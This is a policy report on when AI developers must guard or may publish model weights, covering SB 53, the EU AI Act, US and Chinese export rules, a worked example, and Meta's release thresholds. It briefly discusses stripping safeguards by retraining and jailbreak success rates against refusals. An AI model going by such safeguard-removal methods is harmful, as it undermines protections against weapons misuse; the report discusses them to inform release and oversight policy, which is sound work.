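California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders.

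California's law doesn't set a minimum level of security for unreleased model weights. A company describes its own practices and then has to follow them, so modest defences could satisfy the law if the company is honest about them. The law doesn't define "unreleased". Because the word describes the weights, it most naturally includes the weights of a closed model that anyone can pay to use. The framework requirement doesn't mention source code or training techniques.

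Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that caught a spy copying its best model would probably have nothing to report under that heading until someone was hurt or killed. This gap is odd because the state would learn of the theft too late to prepare for the harm.

Publishing the weights ends the duty to protect them but not the company's other duties. The law counts making a model available for copying as deploying it. A large developer that publishes a new frontier model must therefore release a transparency report, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, no later than it releases the weights. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the report, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version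 for five years.

SB 53 also contains its own version of marginal risk. A developer may disregard the danger from information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. So a company can't excuse dangerous biological advice from its new model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same advice. This rule avoids the problem of small steps described earlier.

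### The EU's exemption and where it stops

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to share parts of it with companies that build on the model and, on request, with regulators. Developers are exempt from this if they publish the weights and release the model under a free and open-source licence, presumably because anyone building on the model can then examine it directly. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude from the exemption licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses, so the Kimi K3 licence would presumably not qualify.

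The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Most of the models in this report's main examples are large, so the exemption may not cover many of them.

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) or, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other methods. The duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. For models with systemic risk, companies that sign the Code must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop and protect the models against them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of the measures, such as a register of every device that stores the weights and regular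 searches of data centres for unauthorised people or equipment. The Code cites RAND's report on securing weights as relevant guidance but doesn't require a particular RAND level.

These security measures apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The *Code of Practice* also exempts any model with capabilities inferior to those of at least one model that people can already download, because a thief has little reason to steal the weaker model. One company's release can therefore end another company's security duties. The commitment gives no method for comparing models with different strengths, so a developer could call its model inferior because it is worse at programming, even if it is better at biology.

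A company that signs the Code can't avoid its other commitments by publishing. It may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and it must justify that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and must suit the way it plans to release the model. On a strict reading, a developer would find this very hard to achieve for a dangerous open model, because attackers can still remove safeguards easily. The Code suggests that a developer could hold back the weights at first and offer access in stages. It also lists withdrawing or recalling a model as a possible response to unacceptable risk, which is impossible once the weights are published.

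### American export rules

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the first American export rule for model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls on goods and technology with military uses, describes the rule in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* as a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to many countries. The rule did not cover published weights.

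The rule also exempted the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The threshold would therefore rise as companies published larger models. If the most advanced published model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no licence, even though it was above the original limit.

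This has the same logic as the EU's exemption for weaker models, but it compares computing power instead of ability. Since better techniques let developers do more with less computing, a newer closed model could take fewer operations to train than an older open one and still be far more capable, and the rule would have left it uncontrolled.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. This regulation mainly restricts foreign data centres from supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

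Meanwhile, the government had tried to control closed models directly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice and switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the order four days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

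The order's legal basis was doubtful. For years the Bureau had advised companies that using software over the internet wasn't an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, architecture or code, so calling the answer an export of the model is a considerable stretch.

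According to the essay, giving a foreign employee the weights themselves is probably an export. Export rules restrict showing source code to foreigners inside the United States, but not object code, the compiled form that computers run. Weights resemble object code in several ways, so a company could argue that showing them to foreign employees is also unrestricted. The essay instead treats weights as "technology" because, together with the architecture, they are the whole working model.

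Export law has long made an exception for software that is already widely available. If that exception also covers published weights, a model like Fable could need a licence while its weights are secret but not once its owner publishes them.

### Where American policy on open weights stands

No federal export rule now specifically restricts publishing model weights. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended monitoring open models for danger while keeping the option of restricting future ones. The current administration is more enthusiastic about open models. Its AI Action Plan describes them as vital for innovation, research and secure use of AI, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

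In August 2026, the White House told leading AI companies how it would test models for hacking ability before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that this voluntary review would exclude open models. In *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua cited people familiar with the plan who thought the government might add open models later if their abilities jumped. The government has kept the framework private. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, and called it a "de facto" licensing system.

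Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for leaving out open models. The first is that the government may want American companies to publish more of them and compete with Chinese ones, which fits the government's other statements. The second is that a safety review would be ineffective because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after downloading it. But that is a reason to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, rather than to skip the test.

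### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Their announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

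Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation of draft changes to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The rules for AI technologies on the "restricted" part of the list depend on how the technology leaves China.

| How a Chinese company offers the technology abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or requests from other programs | No export licence |
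| As a small version that runs on the user's own device | No export licence |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says automatic licences are approved more or less on filing. They still give the government advance notice of a release and a procedure it could tighten later. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television, which said on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The interim system evidently didn't delay them for long.

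AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to China's competition with the United States. China would control transfers of a model but not online access to it, whereas the American order of June restricted online access to a model whose weights had never left Anthropic.

The draft also has a "prohibited" category, which includes AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, while AI-assisted discovery of security flaws is only restricted. The distinction could matter for the successors of GLM-5.3, which is skilled at hacking. If regulators decided that a new model contained the prohibited technology, an automatic licence presumably wouldn't be available, but the ministry's explanation doesn't make clear whether a general-purpose model could fall into that category.

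### Guarding a file that the company may give away

A company can have a legal duty to keep a file secret one day and be free to publish it the next. These rules are compatible, and companies already follow similar ones for financial results. A listed company has to keep its unpublished results confidential until it announces them to all investors at once. The rule is meant to stop a few people from getting the results early and trading on them, not to keep the results from the public.

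Stolen weights are similar in one respect, since the thief has the model and defenders may not know that anyone does. A theft can also happen before the developer has finished testing. If the tests then show that the model is too dangerous to publish, the developer can cancel the release but can't get the stolen copy back. Most closed models are never published, so the duty to guard them lasts as long as the weights exist.

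Once a model's weights are published, there is no secret left to guard. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls then have to work at other points.

In the United States, a government that requires a licence before publication also risks a constitutional challenge that it wouldn't face for requiring locks on a data centre. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since people can't read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but argues that any licensing system should still include protections for speech.

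All this explains why a duty to guard weights should end at publication, but not why a company should be free to publish. The rules make sense together only if somebody checks the model's dangers before the company publishes it. Companies that sign the EU's Code must make that check and justify the result to a regulator. California requires large developers to publish their assessments but doesn't limit the danger they may accept. The American rule of January 2025 required no such check. A company that failed to get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them instead, and that customer could have downloaded them.

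*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the January rule, which left most open-source development outside the controls. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* raises a similar one about the White House review. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues against exempting them from requirements to reduce risk.

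The exemptions reward publication, but probably not enough to persuade a company that makes its money by selling access to its model, since it would lose far more in sales than it saved on licences and security staff. The reward matters more to a company like Meta or Nvidia, which earns its money elsewhere and may be close to indifferent about publishing. For such a company, an exemption from testing also removes a chance to find a reason not to publish.

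Supporters of open models answer that controls wouldn't work. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous, and that governments should match the way a developer releases each model to its risks. A later article there warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models. Both are good arguments against a ban, but a required test before release would be a much smaller burden and would still let developers publish most models. It could delay an American release while a Chinese competitor went ahead, so the disadvantage to American developers depends partly on whether China uses its own licences to examine models or only to count them.

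## Deciding asset by asset and testing the policy for coherence

The law leaves most of the decision to the company, which can ask five questions about each asset. What would someone gain by getting hold of it? Would it stay secret? Who could publication harm? What benefits could publication bring? Which legal duties apply?

The order matters because a company that estimates revenue before looking for dangers will be tempted to find few. Legal duties come last because some depend on the earlier answers. For example, a developer can't justify a release to the EU's AI Office until it has assessed the risks.

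### Which answers settle the matter

| Question | What can settle the matter | What only tips the balance |
|---|---|---|
| What would a holder gain? | Nothing useful, so guarding it wastes money | A saving for competitors |
| Would it stay secret? | It is already public, so there is nothing to guard | Thieves or rivals may get it within months |
| Whom could publication harm? | Many people, severely and permanently, so the company must not publish | A few people, in ways that existing models already allow |
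| What would publication bring? | No answer settles it | Repairs, audits, savings, new customers |
| Which legal duties apply? | The law forbids publication | Publication would end some duties |

A high chance of theft only tips the balance, because publication also reaches people who could never have stolen the asset.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to estimate how much publishing a model would add to different groups' abilities. Some groups would get an equally good model anyway, through theft, distillation or a competitor's release. If a group does so at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), and publication adds only what the group would otherwise have lacked. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, the attackers would have a 39 percent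 chance of still lacking such a model and the defenders a 50 percent chance, so publication would add slightly more to the defenders' abilities. But casual criminals have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication would give them nearly all of its ability.

Commey then compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model behind a controlled service was the best policy in 2.5 percent of cases in the quarter of combinations with the least casual misuse, and in 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. The speed at which capable attackers found substitutes mattered less. The share fell from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest. These percentages are not probabilities and depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, but they illustrate why a company can't settle the matter by pointing out that foreign spies might steal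 the model.

The company can also choose an option between full publication and full secrecy. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models, must restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and must suspend the release of red-zone models. A model qualifies for the green zone only if its risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards.

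Thinking Machines is an AI developer that publishes its Inkling models and runs Tinker, a fine-tuning service. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a useful intermediate stage, in which customers can fine-tune a model while the provider keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut off access. This gives customers much of what they want from open weights, though it also lets them do more harm than an ordinary paid service would.

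A delay helps only if defenders use it. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need an average of two years to put protections in place, while attackers need an average of three months to get an equivalent model elsewhere. If the developer gives defenders a one-year head start, the defenders have an 11 percent chance of finishing before the attackers catch up. Even an unlimited head start would raise that only to 11.1 percent. A developer in this position should focus on helping defenders work faster rather than on extending the delay.

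When the evidence is unclear, the company needs a default. Thinking Machines' rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Publishing weights requires much stronger evidence than publishing a system prompt, because the company can replace a system prompt.

### How long a secret lasts

To decide what secrecy is worth, the company has to estimate how long it would last. Suppose that a secret is worth having for T months, after which something better replaces it, and that the company loses it with chance q each month. The company has the secret for the first month, still has it in the second with chance 1 − q, in the third with chance (1 − q)², and so on. Adding these up gives the average duration in months:

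(1 − (1 − q)^T) / q

A secret worth having for 12 months lasts an average of 9.2 of those months if the monthly risk q is 5 percent, and 3.9 if q is 25 percent. The fivefold increase in risk doesn't cut the average to a fifth because, at 5 percent, the secret has a 54 percent chance of lasting the whole year, after which the company no longer needs it.

Very few secrets have a measured lifetime, but software flaws that someone has found and learned to exploit without telling the software's maker do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND estimate that 6.9 years passed, on average, before an outsider disclosed such a flaw. If the monthly chance of disclosure, q, was constant, it was about 1.2 percent, and a flaw would have stayed secret for an average of 11.2 of its first 12 months. AI has probably made q much higher since then.

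A company can estimate q for its own secrets by adding up the chances of losing them in different ways. Commey does this with separate rates for theft, leaks, distillation and independent development. The result is still a rough guess, and q is seldom constant. It can jump when the company launches a product, because competitors then know that the product is possible.

### An invented example

Larkspur is an invented company that sells access to a language model. It has two secrets, the model's weights and a technique that makes training cheaper. It expects each to be worth keeping secret for a year. The weights sit on a few guarded servers, but many researchers know the technique and other companies are working on the same problem.

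| | Weights | Training technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the secret each month | 5 percent | 25 percent |
| Average duration | 9.2 months | 3.9 months |
| Value of each month of secrecy | $10 million | $4 million |
| Total value of secrecy | $92 million | $15.5 million |
| Cost of guarding it for the year | $30 million | $10 million |
| Value of secrecy after that cost | $62 million | $5.5 million |
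| Value of publishing | $40 million | $8 million |

The value of publishing includes improvements that outsiders make and researchers who join Larkspur because they admire its work. On these figures, Larkspur should keep the weights secret and publish the technique.

The decision about the weights is fairly unlikely to change, but a small change in the estimates could reverse the one about the technique. Secrecy would be worth more than publication if the monthly chance of losing the technique were below about 21 percent, rather than the estimated 25 percent. Larkspur could try to lower the chance with stricter security, but the effect would be limited because another team could still find the technique. Suppose that the 25 percent combines a 10 percent chance of a leak with a 17 percent chance that another team finds it. Even if Larkspur stopped every leak, the technique would stay secret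 for only 5.3 months on average, and keeping it secret would be justified only if the extra security cost less than about $3 million.

The two decisions also affect each other. If competitors used the published technique to catch up with Larkspur's model just one month sooner, the weights would be worth guarding for 11 months instead of 12. That would cost Larkspur $5.7 million, more than the $2.5 million it gained by publishing the technique, so it would do better to keep both the technique and the weights secret. After deciding about each asset separately, a company should therefore check how each decision affects the others.

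Now suppose Larkspur's tests find that, with its safeguards removed, the model would give a small group substantial help in making a biological weapon, far more than any existing model or textbook offers. At the same time, a chip manufacturer offers Larkspur $200 million to publish the weights. Publishing is now worth $240 million to Larkspur, while secrecy is worth only $62 million.

Larkspur could try to include the danger in its calculation. If publication had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an attack that did $100 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $100 million. Publishing would still be worth more, at $140 million against $62 million. But Larkspur would receive the money, while strangers would bear nearly all the damage. Commey models a private developer's interests as its profit minus only the share of the harm it has to bear. If Larkspur expected to bear 5 percent,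 it would count the danger as $5 million.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a guess. Larkspur has $200 million to gain from guessing low, and it couldn't withdraw the weights if it guessed wrong. It should therefore treat severe misuse as a limit on what it may publish, not as a loss that enough revenue can offset.

The limit has to apply only above a stated level of evidence, because no capable model is entirely free of such dangers and a stricter limit would forbid all publication. That evidence could be a test in which the retrained model helps novices substantially more than what they could already get, a difference known as its marginal risk. Larkspur may also weigh safety benefits against safety harms. It can count infections that publication would help many hospitals prevent, but not the chip manufacturer's money. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the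 Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, but concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model if it discovers the dangers after release. That is a good reason to be strictest with the most capable models, whose dangers people understand least.

The test result should change Larkspur's security as well as its release plans. Larkspur chose to spend $30 million on guarding the weights because of the sales they brought in. Theft of the weights could now lead to deaths, so Larkspur should pay for stronger protection even if the extra spending never earns anything back. RAND allows different security levels for different assets, so Larkspur needn't protect the training technique equally well unless the technique would make other people's models dangerous in the same way.

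### Five tests of coherence

A company can follow this procedure honestly or make its decisions first and find security reasons for them later. Outsiders seldom see the discussions, but they can compare what the company says with what it does. A policy is a coherent security policy if the company's stated security reasons, applied alike to every asset, explain what it guards and what it publishes. Five tests help to check this:

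1. The company asks the same questions about every asset.
2. It writes down its thresholds for release before it sees the test results.
3. It guards nothing that one of its published assets already reveals.
4. It secures a model's weights until it has decided to release them.
5. Its decisions follow changes in risk, and not only changes in revenue.

An outsider can start by applying the company's reason for guarding one asset to its other assets. If a company says it keeps its server code secret because attackers would study it, it should be able to explain why it lets attackers study its model. It may have a good reason, but having always published its models isn't one. Özcan and colleagues also reject precedent as a basis for release.

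Written thresholds matter because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to decide that the results are good enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists thresholds for dangerous abilities and measures to secure the weights among the common elements.

The way a company words its thresholds determines how much they restrict it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models into three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. A model is high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes the framework describes, such as the spread of biological weapons. Meta may release such a model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. This is a real commitment, but how much it restricts Meta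 depends largely on who decides what counts as substantial. Meta may also consider factors outside the framework in its final decision. That is reasonable, since a model can be unsuitable for release without threatening a catastrophe, but it means outsiders can't tell from the framework why Meta has kept a moderate-risk model closed.

Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Outsiders can examine this reasoning, but the company says it still has to work out what evidence should move a model to the next stage of release and what should stop it. Until it does, nobody can check its next decision against a rule it set beforehand.

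Commey suggests that for each release, a company should record the period it is considering, the groups the release would affect, and its estimate of each group's chance of getting the ability with and without publication, along with the evidence. The company should also list the events that would lead it to reconsider the decision, such as a foreign release of similar weights or a large fall in the cost of running the model.

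Another mistake is to guard information that the company has already revealed. Published weights reveal the model's architecture, for example, so a company that publishes them gains no security by keeping secret a document that describes the same architecture. The company can still have good reason to guard training methods that the weights don't reveal. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that trade-secret law makes a similar distinction.

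Even a company that expects to publish its weights must secure them before release. If its staff treat publication as certain, they may guard the file carelessly, and someone could steal it before a safety test leads the company to cancel the release. Meta promises stricter control of the weights for high-risk and critical models, but for critical models only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It seems odd to let cost limit the protection of the most dangerous models. Meta partly makes up for this by allowing development of a critical model to continue only if the catastrophic risks are acceptable. For models of moderate or lower risk, its security measures depend on how it plans to release them.

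It is harder to tell whether a company's decisions follow risk or revenue, because a more capable model tends to be both more dangerous to publish and more valuable to sell. If a company stops publishing when its models get much better, either motive would explain the decision. Outsiders learn more from cases where risk and revenue would lead to different decisions.

For example, publishing an old closed model adds little danger once open models from other developers can do everything it can. A company that kept the model closed only because of the risk should then be willing to publish it. Thinking Machines accepts this reasoning when it writes that a model held back today can become less risky later. If the company still refuses, it must have another reason, such as revenue, a legal dispute about the training data, or a technique that the weights would reveal.

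The same test applies to companies that publish. If a competitor's new tool makes an open developer's next model far more useful to criminals, the developer should reconsider its release plans, even if publication would still attract as many customers. Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its training data, tools or form of release changes materially. Meta promises to update its published risk report when it turns a closed model into an open one.

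### Two objections

A company can guard one asset and publish another and still be consistent, although some people will say that if it trusts the public with a model, it should also trust the public with its app's code. Consistency requires the company to apply the same reasons to each asset, and those reasons can lead to different decisions when the assets differ. For example, publishing an app's server code might expose its users to attack and give outsiders little they could use, whereas publishing a weak model might harm nobody and help thousands of researchers.

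Any two assets differ somehow, so this reply works only if the company names a difference that affects security. The main differences between code and weights are reasons to guard weights more carefully. For example, the company can't repair copies of a model that misusers hold. So a company that guards its code and publishes its weights has to show that this particular model would do little harm if other people had it, or that its benefits to safety outweigh the harm.

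A company can follow a real security policy and still profit from it. A bank's vault, for example, protects both the bank's profits and its customers' savings. Similarly, a developer that sells access to a dangerous model can keep the weights secret to protect both the public and its sales. If a model is harmless and complements something else the developer sells, the developer can publish it for profit without endangering anyone. In each case, the security reasons should be enough to justify the decision without the commercial ones.

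### When a business policy is described in security terms

A company's policy can be coherent without being a security policy. The company may publish whatever brings in customers and keep secret whatever competitors could sell. Revenue would then explain all its decisions, and there would be nothing wrong with that as long as the published assets were safe. The company would mislead people only if it presented these decisions as security measures.

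Governments face a similar temptation under world trade rules, which let them restrict trade to protect "essential security interests". A World Trade Organization panel, as quoted in *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), held that governments must use this exception in good faith and can't escape their obligations by "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests. No such rule binds AI companies in general, but the distinction is just as useful for judging the reasons they give.

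The label matters because other people rely on it. A customer who believes a company keeps its weights secret for safety may expect it to keep doing so when secrecy stops being profitable. A government may give a developer an exemption because it believes openness improves security, even though the developer publishes to weaken a competitor. Commey points out that commercial interests can lead to too much secrecy or too much openness. A closed developer keeps the revenue from restricting access but doesn't bear the loss of the defensive work that outsiders could have done with the model. An open developer gains users and influence while other people bear the harm from misuse.

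Whether Larkspur has a business policy or a security policy depends on why it keeps its weights secret. At first, it has found no serious danger, and it keeps the weights closed because secrecy is worth $22 million more than publication. That is a sensible business decision, but if Larkspur told the public that it was protecting them, it would be presenting a business policy as a security policy. Later, when tests show that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, Larkspur turns down $200 million and keeps the weights closed for security.

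## Judging the policies of Meta and other developers

Larkspur's reasons are easy to judge because the example includes them. Real companies explain only some of their decisions, and either danger or money could often explain the same decision. Meta is the most useful company to examine because in just over three years it has published its best weights, stopped publishing weights, and started again while keeping the best ones private.

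### Meta's releases from Llama 2 to Muse Wonder

After the first Llama models leaked, Meta chose to publish their successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. Its licence let most businesses use the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. When Llama 3 followed in April 2024, Meta also announced the largest model of that generation but didn't publish its weights until 96 days later. In April 2025 it published two Llama 4 models and announced a third, much larger one called Behemoth. The analyst firm RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* notes that Meta never published Behemoth's weights.

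Llama 4 met with mixed reviews and admissions of gaming benchmarks, according to VentureBeat. Zuckerberg then reorganised Meta's AI work in the summer of 2025 under Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of Scale AI. That July, Zuckerberg also published a letter about "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. VentureBeat reports that he wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. Fortune (2025) quotes his warning that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", although he still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible. He didn't name any ability that would make Meta stop publishing.

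On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new group, and kept its weights secret. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was also withholding the architecture and code but hoped to open later versions. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a stricter safety framework and a safety report on Muse Spark.

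Four months later, Zuckerberg argued for openness again in his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He presented distributing superintelligence widely as a safeguard against concentrated power, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Zuckerberg also opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted the US government to remove obstacles for American ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

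Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, with the essay. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows nearly any use, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan describes as the company's most advanced model on the market at the time.

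Meta kept the promise in October by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open, but by then it had better models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated 12 October, three days before the release, introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models, available only through its own services. Prices start at 20 cents per million tokens for the basic version, and subscriptions that include the full version cost up to $200 a month, according to the Chinese technology news report *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿* from TMTPost.

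Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, relays Wang's explanation, as reported by Bloomberg, that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Only the security reason is clearly about danger, since "performance" could mean that Meta's own servers run the model better, or that Meta doesn't want competitors to have a model this good.

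The licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than Glimmer's. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once it takes in more than $20 million in 12 months, the same threshold Moonshot set for Kimi K3. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids use in the military or critical infrastructure.

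Kitson links the release to the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act. The hosting clause makes this link doubtful, because the European Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if some commercial uses need a separate agreement. Glimmer's licence fits the exemption much better.

### What Meta's thresholds require

A company can set thresholds so high that they never stop a release, so the details matter. The framework Meta adopted in April covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and loss of control over AI. Staff first test a version of the model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the model one of three risk levels, and the level determines what Meta must do before release.

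For hacking, the tests begin with simple challenges, each with a single target and few defences. Meta measures how often the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the rate is below 75 percent in every category of challenge, the model's risk is "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta treats the model as high-risk for the time being and won't release it until staff have tried it on harder tasks.

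This first threshold is fairly sensitive. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 75 percent when p is only about 13 percent.

Results on the harder tasks determine whether the high rating stands, and Meta gives two examples that would confirm it. In one, the model breaks into a realistic company-sized network from start to finish, at least once in ten attempts, without setting off an alarm. In the other, testers get working code for an agent that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. GLM-5.3, another company's model, would probably have met the second condition, since Epoch AI's staff used it to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users. Meta's rule would therefore probably have stopped that model's release.

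The framework also accounts for risk that grows in small steps from one model to the next. Meta asks whether a model makes an attack much cheaper or faster than it would be without advanced AI, so it can't justify a dangerous release by saying that a competitor has already published something similar. California's law treats dangerous information in much the same way.

A model can qualify for release if its risk was moderate or lower before Meta added safeguards, or if the safeguards reduced a higher risk to that level. The second option makes sense for a closed model. For example, Meta says that a model above the moderate level should refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of the dangerous questions in a biology test called BioTIER, and at least 40 percent when testers use standard tricks to get around its training. Up to 60 percent of these attempts could then succeed, but the developer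 of a closed model can also use filters and ban accounts.

People can retrain a model after downloading its weights. Under Meta's rules, staff should consider attackers who do this when a model's weights will be public, and should train the model on dangerous tasks themselves to find the upper limit of its abilities. No known safeguard withstands every attempt to remove it by retraining. On a strict reading of the rules, Meta can therefore publish weights only if the model's risk is moderate or lower without safeguards.

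Meta wrote in October that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds for release and that its safeguards were strong, but didn't make clear whether the model was safe enough without those safeguards or only with them. If it was safe enough without them, the extra safety training is a useful precaution, but if Meta relied on that training to reduce the risk, the release depends on something attackers can remove. This is the first thing to look for in the model card and in the full evaluation report, which Meta had yet to publish on release day.

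Meta's benchmark scores give only a rough idea of how dangerous Muse Spark Open is. The model scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, below GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 and well below Kimi K3's 85. Criminals who want a model that writes code could already download a better one. But Muse Spark Open beat every competitor Meta listed on MCP-Atlas, with a score of 89.2. That benchmark tests whether a model can choose the right tools from 220, and a long attack also requires a model to pick tools and use them in the right order. Neither benchmark measures hacking, so the scores can't replace the missing report.

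Other American developers use comparable thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates an ability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Google sets "critical capability levels" and recommends how strongly to protect a model's weights at each. Amazon has promised not to release a model that crosses its thresholds unless adequate safeguards are in place. METR's comparison of twelve safety policies included these three companies as well as Anthropic and Meta, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral, which publish their largest models. Thresholds matter most for companies that publish their models, because a closed developer can switch off a model it has misjudged.

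### Applying the five tests to Meta

Meta uses different criteria for different assets, at least in public. Its framework covers advanced models but not product code, and Zuckerberg gave a business reason for treating Instagram's code differently. Because that reason is commercial, the difference isn't a contradiction, but Meta can't present the whole arrangement as a security policy.

Meta does better on written thresholds. Its framework was public six months before Muse Spark Open, with numbers that outsiders can check. However, the October announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", while the April document is called the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". This may be only a change of name, since Meta had renamed its framework before. If the thresholds changed too, the new ones should have been in place before staff tested the model.

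The August promise is a bigger concern. Meta said publicly that it would publish Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, before it had added safety training and judged whether the result was fit for release. If the tests weren't finished in August, anyone who found a serious problem would have had to ask Zuckerberg to break a public promise. The release came about two months later, so the date evidently wasn't fixed, but a company that wants honest tests should announce a release after it has the results.

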